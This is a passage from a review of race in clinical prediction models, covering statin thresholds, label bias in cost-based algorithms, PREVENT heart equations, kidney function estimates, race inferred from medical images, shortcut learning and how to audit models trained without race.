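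One analysis assigns a benefit of 1 unit to treating somebody who would otherwise get the disease, and the same cost to every treatment, whether or not the patient needed it. A sensible threshold for treatment is the risk at which the expected benefit equals the cost. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the analysis uses a threshold of 7.5%, which implies that treating one person costs 0.075 units.

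Suppose a model without race wrongly puts 1,000 people below this threshold when their true risk is 8.5%. Treating them all would have brought 85 units of benefit and 75 units of harm, so the mistake loses 10 units of net benefit. If their true risk had been 20%, it would have lost 125. Mistakes about people near the threshold lose little because treatment does them little net good or harm.

Coots and colleagues applied this to three models that American doctors were using, all of which included race. They removed race by averaging each person's predictions across the racial groups, weighting each group by its share of the people with the same other risk factors.

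| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT screening |
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| People whose decision stays the same | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Units gained by including race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
| Units gained by using the model without race instead of treating nobody, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |

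The predictions without race were badly calibrated for some groups and understated the risk of heart disease and lung cancer in Black people. But including race increased the models' benefit by only about 0.5% for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 units of benefit per 10,000 people in any of the three models.

These estimates assume that the models with race are correct, which favours including race. They also assume that the thresholds are in the right place, since a mistake near a badly chosen threshold can be harmful. The second assumption is one reason not to apply the result to the 5th-percentile limit for lung function.

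The gains from including race are larger when treatment is scarce. If a health system could give statins only to the quarter of people at highest risk, the threshold would rise to about 12%. A person wrongly turned away at a risk of 13% would lose 0.055 units, over five times as much as the person at 8.5% in the earlier example. Coots and colleagues estimate that Black patients would then gain 533 units per 10,000 people from the model without race, and about 80 more if the model included race.

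Removing race changes more decisions in some other models. When Kerlikowske and colleagues removed it from the advanced breast cancer model, the share of Black women rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 58.5% to 24.1%, so at least a third of Black women must have changed category. The breast cancer model that Coots and colleagues tested predicts any invasive breast cancer rather than advanced disease, and Black women develop breast cancer less often than White women but die of it more often. The value of including race therefore has to be worked out for each model and each decision.

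The GUIDE panel reached a similar position on models that help a doctor and patient choose a treatment together. In that setting, the patient mainly needs an accurate prediction, because too much treatment and too little can both do harm. The panel accepts race in such a model if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to matter in practice and not explained by other information that doctors can easily collect. The panel also says that a model without race may often be preferable even when race improves accuracy, since the practical gain can be small.

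When a model's scores determine who gets a scarce treatment, patients want a high score, not just an accurate one. The panel thinks accuracy alone cannot settle what is fair in these cases. Giving treatment to those at highest risk may do the most good overall but still benefit some groups more than others.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the outcome in the data is the one that matters. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review by Coots, Linn and colleagues, describes a well-known case where it was not. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

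In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that scored patients on their predicted healthcare costs to select them for a programme. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. But the Black patients were sicker, with 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients at the score that qualified a patient for the programme. Less money is spent on Black patients who are equally ill, partly because they have less access to care, and an accurate prediction of spending reproduces that difference.

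Statisticians call this label bias, because the recorded label (cost) is a poor measure of what the model's users care about (illness). Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual measures of performance cannot detect it. Calibration looked fine, and an AUC for cost would have too. Adding race would have made matters worse if it had further lowered the model's predicted costs for Black patients.

Risk models avoid the objection to outcome validation only if the outcome is measured reliably. Death certificates record death reliably, but a diagnosis depends on whether somebody saw a doctor. Coots and colleagues give the example of a diabetes model. If researchers count only people who say a doctor has diagnosed them, the model will tend to understate diabetes in groups with less access to care. Adding the results of a blood test given to everybody in the study largely solves the problem.

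Finding label bias requires knowing how the outcome got into the data, but not fully explaining why one group has more disease, which is usually harder.

### When the inputs are less reliable for one group

A model can also predict the right outcome from information that is more reliable for some patients than for others. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors learn by asking patients. They used data on 77,836 Black and White adults, most recruited at community health centres in the southeastern United States.

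Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to develop the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%), and more said they did not know their family history. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer. A reported family history was not associated with higher odds among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.72 to 1.29).

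A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everybody. In this model, a family history multiplied the odds by 1.26, which is too little for White participants and apparently too much for Black participants. The model also counted the lack of a recorded family history as equally strong evidence of lower risk in both groups.

Zink and colleagues then added race to the model and let the weight of family history vary by race. The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. But the model without race had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and the new model was better calibrated for both. Black participants, who made up 69% of the whole sample, went from 66% to 74% of the half with the highest predicted risk.

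The race term clearly helped, but under-reporting of family history can explain only a little of its effect. If Black participants had a family history as often as White participants, and it raised their risk as much, fewer than 3% of Black participants without a recorded history would actually have one. This would raise the odds in that group by about 2%. In the model with race, Black participants without a recorded history had 38% higher odds than comparable White participants. Zink and colleagues accept that screening, access to care and the environment probably contribute.

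Missing reports on that scale also would not make family history useless as a predictor among Black participants, because they would lower its odds ratio only from 1.74 to about 1.71. For family history to lose its predictive value, many of the histories that Black participants did report would have to be wrong too, or something else would have to weaken the link. The study is good evidence that one formula can fit two groups badly, but weaker evidence that poor records are the main cause.

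### Heart-risk equations without race

The Pooled Cohort Equations, published in 2013, include race in estimating the risk of a heart attack or stroke. American cardiologists have replaced them with the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association released in 2023. PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function to familiar risk factors such as age, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking. An optional version adds a score for deprivation in the patient's postal area.

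In March 2026 the main American guideline on cholesterol adopted PREVENT for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026). A table from the guideline, reproduced in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), shows that the two sets of equations have similar C statistics but PREVENT is much better calibrated in every demographic group. Its risk estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower. Two models can thus rank patients about equally well even when one estimates nearly twice as much risk as the other for a typical patient.

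The developers made the change to correct the older equations' overestimation of risk and to avoid treating race as a cause of heart disease. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) tested the new equations on 361,778 patients in northern California. PREVENT predicted heart attacks, strokes and related events better than the older equations, overall and in each racial group. The table shows its performance for these events. Yan and colleagues take a slope above 1 to mean that the equations predict too little risk, and a slope below 1 to mean that they predict too much.

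| | C statistic | Calibration slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.80 | 0.86 (0.80–0.92) |
| Black | 0.76 | 1.21 (1.10–1.33) |
| Hispanic | 0.78 | 1.03 (0.96–1.10) |
| White | 0.76 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) |

The C statistics are identical for Black and White patients, but the slopes suggest that PREVENT understates risk more for Black patients, which is the kind of error a race term could reduce.

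But a race term would also cause errors, because the model's accuracy differs among Asian groups. The slope was 1.01 for patients of Indian origin, 0.77 for Chinese patients and 0.71 for Filipino patients. Lowering the predictions for all Asian patients would make them more accurate for Chinese and Filipino patients but too low for Indian patients. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that, after adjustment for age and sex, Filipino adults in southern California had cardiovascular events at 1.6 times the rate of Chinese adults.

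*Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, a study of 1,998 people, reports an AUC of 0.77 for PREVENT and 0.71 for the older equations in predicting death from cardiovascular disease, with similar results for each race. This does not show that removing race improved prediction, because PREVENT also uses newer data and adds kidney function, and those changes could fully account for the results. To isolate the effect of race, researchers would have to fit PREVENT twice to the same patients, once with a race term and once without.

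The switch also harms some people if the older equations were right to flag them. The review by Coots and colleagues cites an estimate that about 17 million American adults would no longer qualify for statins or blood-pressure drugs, including a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. According to the review, most of these people probably have risks near the threshold, so they may lose little.

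Replacing race with a measure of the patient's neighbourhood may not reassure the public either. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a medical calculator, but only 47% with a postal code.

### Calculators that kept race

As of May 2026, two professional societies had declined to remove race from their risk calculators, one for thoracic surgery and one for fractures caused by osteoporosis. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, the societies kept race because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much, and the loss would have been unfair to underserved patients.

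Black Americans break their hips less often than White Americans of the same age. A fracture calculator without race would therefore tend to overstate Black patients' risk and understate White patients' risk. Doctors might prescribe bone drugs to Black patients who would gain little from them, while some White patients would go without a drug they needed. Patients deciding whether to have surgery also need an accurate estimate of the danger, and hospitals need one to plan the care that follows.

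However, a race term gives everyone in a broad category the same adjustment, and it can make a social difference look biological. Members of the GUIDE panel raised both concerns and wanted developers to look for better measurements of the factors race stands in for.

The heart and fracture decisions can be consistent. Cardiologists judged that they could leave race out and still predict well for each group, while the other two societies judged that they could not. Both judgements depend on calibration within groups, which developers do not always publish. The makers of a calculator that predicts whether a woman can safely give birth vaginally after a caesarean removed race and reported similar overall accuracy, but the review by Coots and colleagues notes that they did not report accuracy for each racial group. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy within each group, because large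 errors for a small group may barely lower it.

### Kidney function, which doctors can measure

Kidney equations fall between reference equations and risk models. They estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. The estimate, called eGFR, is a volume per minute, whereas a risk model gives the probability of an event. But unlike the healthy lung volume that a reference equation predicts, GFR describes the patient's current state, and doctors can measure it directly by injecting a tracer and timing how fast the kidneys remove it.

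Directly measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter slowly. The older equations gave a Black patient a higher estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) than a White patient with the same creatinine, age and sex. Critics said this made Black patients look healthier than they were and delayed their access to kidney transplants. Many hospitals responded by calculating every patient's eGFR as if the patient were White.

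Researchers could settle which figure was right by comparing both with measured filtration. According to the review by Coots and colleagues, the race term was meant to make the estimates match measured values in both groups, and dropping it made the estimates for Black patients too low. Researchers have since developed an equation that replaces race with cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. The new equation's estimates are approximately right for both groups.

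Khor and colleagues summarise research in which an eGFR equation without race underestimated filtration more in Black patients than in White patients. Leaving race out also reduced the apparent differences between the two groups in the risk of kidney failure and death. If patients with the same eGFR then had more similar risks, a test of equal risk at equal scores would have favoured the equation that measured filtration less accurately. Miller raised the same possibility about lungs.

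The two blood markers could mislead in a similar way. Someone wasting away from cancer loses muscle and produces less creatinine, so his kidneys seem to work better as he gets closer to death. Cystatin C tends to rise with inflammation, smoking and obesity, all of which can shorten life without affecting the kidneys. An estimate based on cystatin C could therefore predict death better than one based on creatinine, or even better than filtration itself, without being a better estimate of filtration.

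Suppose that measured kidney filtration averages half a standard deviation lower in people who die than in people who survive. Measured filtration then predicts death with an AUC of 0.64. Suppose also that a blood marker reflects filtration and inflammation equally, and that inflammation is unrelated to filtration but is also half a standard deviation worse in those who die. The marker then has an AUC of 0.69, although half of its variation is unrelated to filtration. A doctor should therefore prefer the marker for predicting how long a patient will live, but measured filtration for setting the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove.

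Researchers could therefore test outcome validation itself by ranking several eGFR equations twice, first by how closely they match measured filtration and then by how well they predict death. If the two rankings usually agreed, that would be some reason to trust outcome validation where no direct measurement exists, as with P. R.'s expected lung volume. If they often disagreed, choosing a lung equation by its AUC for death would be hard to defend.

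## Machine-learning models that can still infer the removed attribute

Hospitals that stopped using race to estimate kidney function (eGFR) still have years of records with the old estimates. The race correction raised a Black patient's eGFR by about 16%, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. If a developer deletes the race column before training a model on these records, the correction remains in the eGFR column. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* warns that this could affect models for allocating donor organs, because doctors used race-based eGFR to judge whether a patient's kidneys were healthy enough for a heart transplant.

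If the records also include creatinine, age and sex, a model can work out race almost exactly. Those three values determine what the eGFR would be without the race correction, so a recorded eGFR 16% above that figure belongs to a patient the hospital recorded as Black. Old lung-function records reveal race in the same way if they list a GLI-2012 score alongside the patient's volume in litres, age, sex and height.

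In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) describe four ways race correction persists in clinical AI: using race-corrected values, including race as an input, building a separate model for each race, and inferring race from proxy variables. They argue that the obvious remedy fails in each case, often because the data still carry the effects of past decisions.

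A proxy variable indirectly indicates something the model's inputs do not measure. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) gives the examples of insurance type, which can indicate a patient's social and economic position, and arrival by ambulance, which can indicate access to care. The researchers assembled 32 proxy variables that should not directly affect how urgently a patient needs treatment.

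Many weak proxies for race can together predict it accurately. Suppose two groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of ten measurements, which are independent within each group. Any one measurement distinguishes the groups with an AUC of only 0.58, but all ten together reach 0.75, and a hundred would reach 0.98. Real measurements are correlated, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a hospital record can hold thousands of entries and an image has tens of thousands of pixels.

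Developers sometimes look for proxies on purpose. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) describes a method for finding measured variables that account for differences in lung function between racial groups, so that an equation could use them instead of race. The resulting predictions might suit individual patients better, but they would still differ by race on average.

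### Leaving out race and making scores independent of race

Whether a model uses race as an input does not determine whether its scores differ by race. GLI-Global leaves race out and its scores still differ by race, while GLI-2012 includes race and its scores hardly differ by race among healthy people.

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of every group, which is the independence condition applied at one cut-off. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, argue against this rule for models that predict clinical risk. If 20% of one group and 10% of another will have a heart attack, a perfect model flags exactly those people and so breaks the rule. They prefer equalised odds, which is separation at a cut-off, because a perfect model satisfies it.

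A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and calculates its score from them. Researchers may be able to infer a patient's race from the features even if race has no effect on the score. Inferring race from the features therefore shows only that the network could use it.

### Reading race from medical images

In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict self-reported race from 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients in one New York health system. AUC averaged 0.66 across 25 organs, from 0.53 for the pancreas to 0.79 for skin. The average fell only to 0.64 when the training data gave equal weight to each racial category, and comparing patients with similar diagnoses lowered it by about 0.01.

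Pigment may explain the result for skin, but differences in where on the body doctors take samples and which patients they biopsy may also explain it. Chen and colleagues add that being able to predict race from a slide does not prove that a diagnostic model uses race.

In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to recognise disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and then trained a small add-on to predict race from the network's features. The add-on had an AUC of 0.64 on X-rays from the same source and 0.62 on X-rays from elsewhere.

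Cropping the images to the area around the lungs reduced the second figure to 0.59 and left the first unchanged. Diagnosis remained about as accurate, with an AUC of 0.738 on the outside X-rays, compared with 0.742 before cropping. So at least some of the racial information was unnecessary for finding disease.

Some of the information about race may not come from the organ that doctors are examining. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks identified race from heart MRI scans with very high accuracy, relying mostly on areas such as the fat under the skin and on image artefacts. The networks remained accurate when the researchers removed the heart from the images.

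Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to recognise race. The networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, from which radiologists generally consider it impossible to tell a patient's race. Obvious confounders did not explain this performance. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65.

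In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Duffy, Clarke and colleagues found that confounders could explain much more. They trained networks to distinguish White from non-White patients in ultrasound videos of the heart. When both groups had equal numbers of men and women, the AUC was 0.57. As they shifted the White group towards all men and the non-White group towards all women, the AUC approached 0.84, which was also the AUC for recognising sex.

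The network had apparently learned to recognise sex, which would help it predict race only if the test patients had a similarly skewed mix of sex and race. A model that used only the patients' other illnesses had an AUC of 0.62. Both studies can be right, since an X-ray may contain more information about race than an ultrasound video. But an AUC for recognising race also depends on how the groups in the dataset differ, so it is not a fixed property of the type of image.

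### Diagnostic models on balanced test sets

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the diagnosis in the available data without being a sign of the disease. If the patients in a dataset are older than the healthy people, a network can predict the diagnosis well by detecting age. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut works there too. Researchers can detect the shortcut with a balanced test set, which matches people with and without the disease on age and other possible shortcuts.

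*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from 67,842 people in Britain. Of 93 earlier papers on detecting COVID-19 from sound, 44 had reported an AUC or similar score above 0.90. Most of the British volunteers had taken a COVID-19 test because they had symptoms, so symptoms were a much better guide to infection in this group than in the general population.

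Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested a neural network for detecting fractures in X-rays. They first balanced the test set on five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls), then added hospital variables such as the scanner and whether staff had marked the X-ray as urgent.

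Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, studied networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. In one small dataset, the healthy people were younger than the patients. Sharma tested a large pretrained network on this dataset, both as supplied and after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

| Model | AUC, ordinary test set | AUC, balanced test set | Balanced on |
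|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 from voice | 0.846 | 0.619 | Age, sex, symptoms |
| Hip fracture from X-ray | 0.78 | 0.67 | Five patient variables |
| Hip fracture from X-ray | 0.78 | 0.52 | Patient and hospital variables |
| Glaucoma, network as supplied | 0.83 | 0.78 | Age |
| Glaucoma, after fine-tuning | 0.83–0.84 | 0.72–0.74 | Age |

The hip-fracture network did no better than chance when the test data were balanced so that patient and hospital variables could not help it detect fractures. But when Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of test to another team's fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to balance.

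Simple baselines did well in both of the older studies. The five patient variables predicted hip fracture with an AUC of 0.79 without any X-ray, and the hospital variables alone reached 0.89. For COVID-19, Coppock and colleagues built a test set that resembled the general population. On it, a model that used symptoms, age and sex had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for a model that used the recordings. Combining the two gave 0.787, so the recordings added a little.

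The glaucoma result is the most relevant to models that leave out race. Fine-tuning barely changed the ordinary AUC, but it made the network worse at distinguishing patients from healthy people of the same age. The network had come to rely more on age, even though age was not an input. Among healthy eyes, the correlation between age and the glaucoma score rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

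Lung researchers disagree about whether information about a group reflects disease or only an association in the data, and Sharma also addressed a version of this question. Removing the parts of the features that corresponded to age and sex lowered the AUC for glaucoma by 0.03 to 0.09. This could mean that the networks were using age as a shortcut, or that glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways. In pairs of patients and healthy people of similar age, the removal no longer detectably reduced performance, which suggests a shortcut. There were only 79 pairs, so the test could have missed a small biological overlap.

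None of these studies balanced the test set on race. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, using data in which race or sex was associated with the disease, and tested them on data with the association reversed. Accuracy fell substantially when the association was with sex, and less when it was with race. The evidence on race is limited because only 85 people in the main dataset were Black, and the researchers could not make the training and test data differ as much in race as in sex.

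### Removing race from Alzheimer's models

In *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis*, Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict when a person will be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. They trained five kinds of neural network on 98 variables from an American research database of about 55,000 people, then removed sex, race and education in turn and retrained the networks. Predictions were about as accurate as before, and differences between groups often shrank, so the team concluded that leaving out such attributes is "generally acceptable".

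The table shows the results of removing race. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest C statistics among the racial groups.

| Network | C, with race | Change without race | Gap, with race | Change without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.865 | +0.001 | 0.173 | −0.082 |
| DeepHit | 0.862 | +0.001 | 0.189 | −0.086 |
| N-MTLR | 0.864 | +0.002 | 0.186 | +0.002 |
| RPS | 0.860 | 0.000 | 0.149 | −0.036 |
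| RPS+Rank | 0.861 | 0.000 | 0.162 | −0.045 |

The C statistics are good evidence that removing race did not harm the overall ranking in this population, but they do not show why. Race may have added little to the most important predictors, which were age and ratings of memory, orientation and judgement. Alternatively, the remaining variables may have supplied the same information as race. They included an identifier for the research centre, and centres probably differ in the racial makeup of their volunteers. Thrasher and colleagues did not test how well the remaining variables predicted race.

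The narrower gaps are harder to interpret. A gap can narrow because predictions improve for the worst-served group or, as in the colorectal cancer models, because they get worse for the best-served group. The study does not report each group's C statistic, so the cause is unclear. The gap also depends only on how patients are ranked within each group, so it could stay the same even if removing race made the predicted risk too low for every Black patient.

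Calibration within each group would reveal that error. Thrasher and colleagues devised a measure of this, which compares a group's average predicted course with what happened to its members. They report it for the networks that included all the attributes, where calibration was generally better for the groups with the most data. But they report calibration for the networks without race only for everybody together, so predictions that were too high for one group could have cancelled out predictions that were too low for another.

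They call a change significant if it is larger than the standard deviation across three training runs of the original network. That threshold is low, because about one change in three would pass it even if removing an attribute had no effect and the scores were normally distributed across runs. About half of the 90 changes in the full results pass. The racial gap narrowed in four of the five networks, which is probably not just chance, but three runs are little evidence of how the results would differ with other patients.

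The racial gap did not narrow in N-MTLR, and removing sex or education did not clearly make that network fairer either. Thrasher and colleagues infer that its bias came entirely from the other variables. They may be right, in which case deleting the attributes did not solve the problem. But a gap in C statistics can also arise because the disease is harder to predict in one group, or because doctors diagnose it less consistently in that group.

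### Checking a model that leaves out race

Developers need to know patients' race to find out whether a model trained without race still depends on it. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, which compared models trained with and without race, suggests that race may be more suitable for auditing models than for making predictions. A hospital that deletes race from its records cannot do this audit.

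One check is to try to predict the attribute from the model's score. In the small glaucoma dataset, Sharma found that healthy people's scores predicted whether they were 60 or over with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.63. A network should not give healthy eyes a higher disease score just because they are older. If a model predicts future risk, scores that predict race may be correct, since risk may differ between racial groups. Developers should then check whether people of different races with the same score have the same risk.

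Developers who also check the features for the removed attribute need a method at least as flexible as the model that will use those features. After Sharma removed age from one network's features, a linear method could no longer detect it, but a small neural network still identified people aged 60 and over with an AUC of 0.72, the same as before the removal.

Developers can also report the AUC within each group, but a model with similar AUCs across groups can still have different error rates at the cut-off doctors use. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on data from one hospital. None had a significant racial difference in AUC, but in 107 the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged differed significantly by race. Developers should therefore report calibration and error rates at the cut-off for each group.

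They should also train the model with and without the attribute and compare the results within each group. In *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022), adding age group and sex to a model for sleep apnoea reduced its overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the rate from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Removing those attributes would have helped these two groups and made the model slightly worse overall.

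A balanced test set is useful only if developers balance the right variables. When Badgeley and colleagues balanced theirs on age and sex alone, the hip-fracture network's AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Balancing on race would probably not have revealed that the network depended on hospital variables either.

The easiest check is to compare the model with a baseline that uses only demographic information. In a larger eye dataset, age and sex alone predicted cataract with an AUC of 0.73 and glaucoma with 0.63, while Sharma's networks reached about 0.97 and 0.83, so the photographs clearly added predictive information. In the lung-function comparison, a baseline that used only age would probably have predicted death at least as well as the naive equation, which would have made it obvious why that equation succeeded.

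Beating such a baseline does not show that a model has found signs of disease. Adding the X-ray to the five patient variables raised the AUC for hip fracture from 0.79 to 0.86, but when Badgeley and colleagues balanced the hospital variables as well as the patient variables, the same kind of network could not distinguish a broken hip from an intact one.
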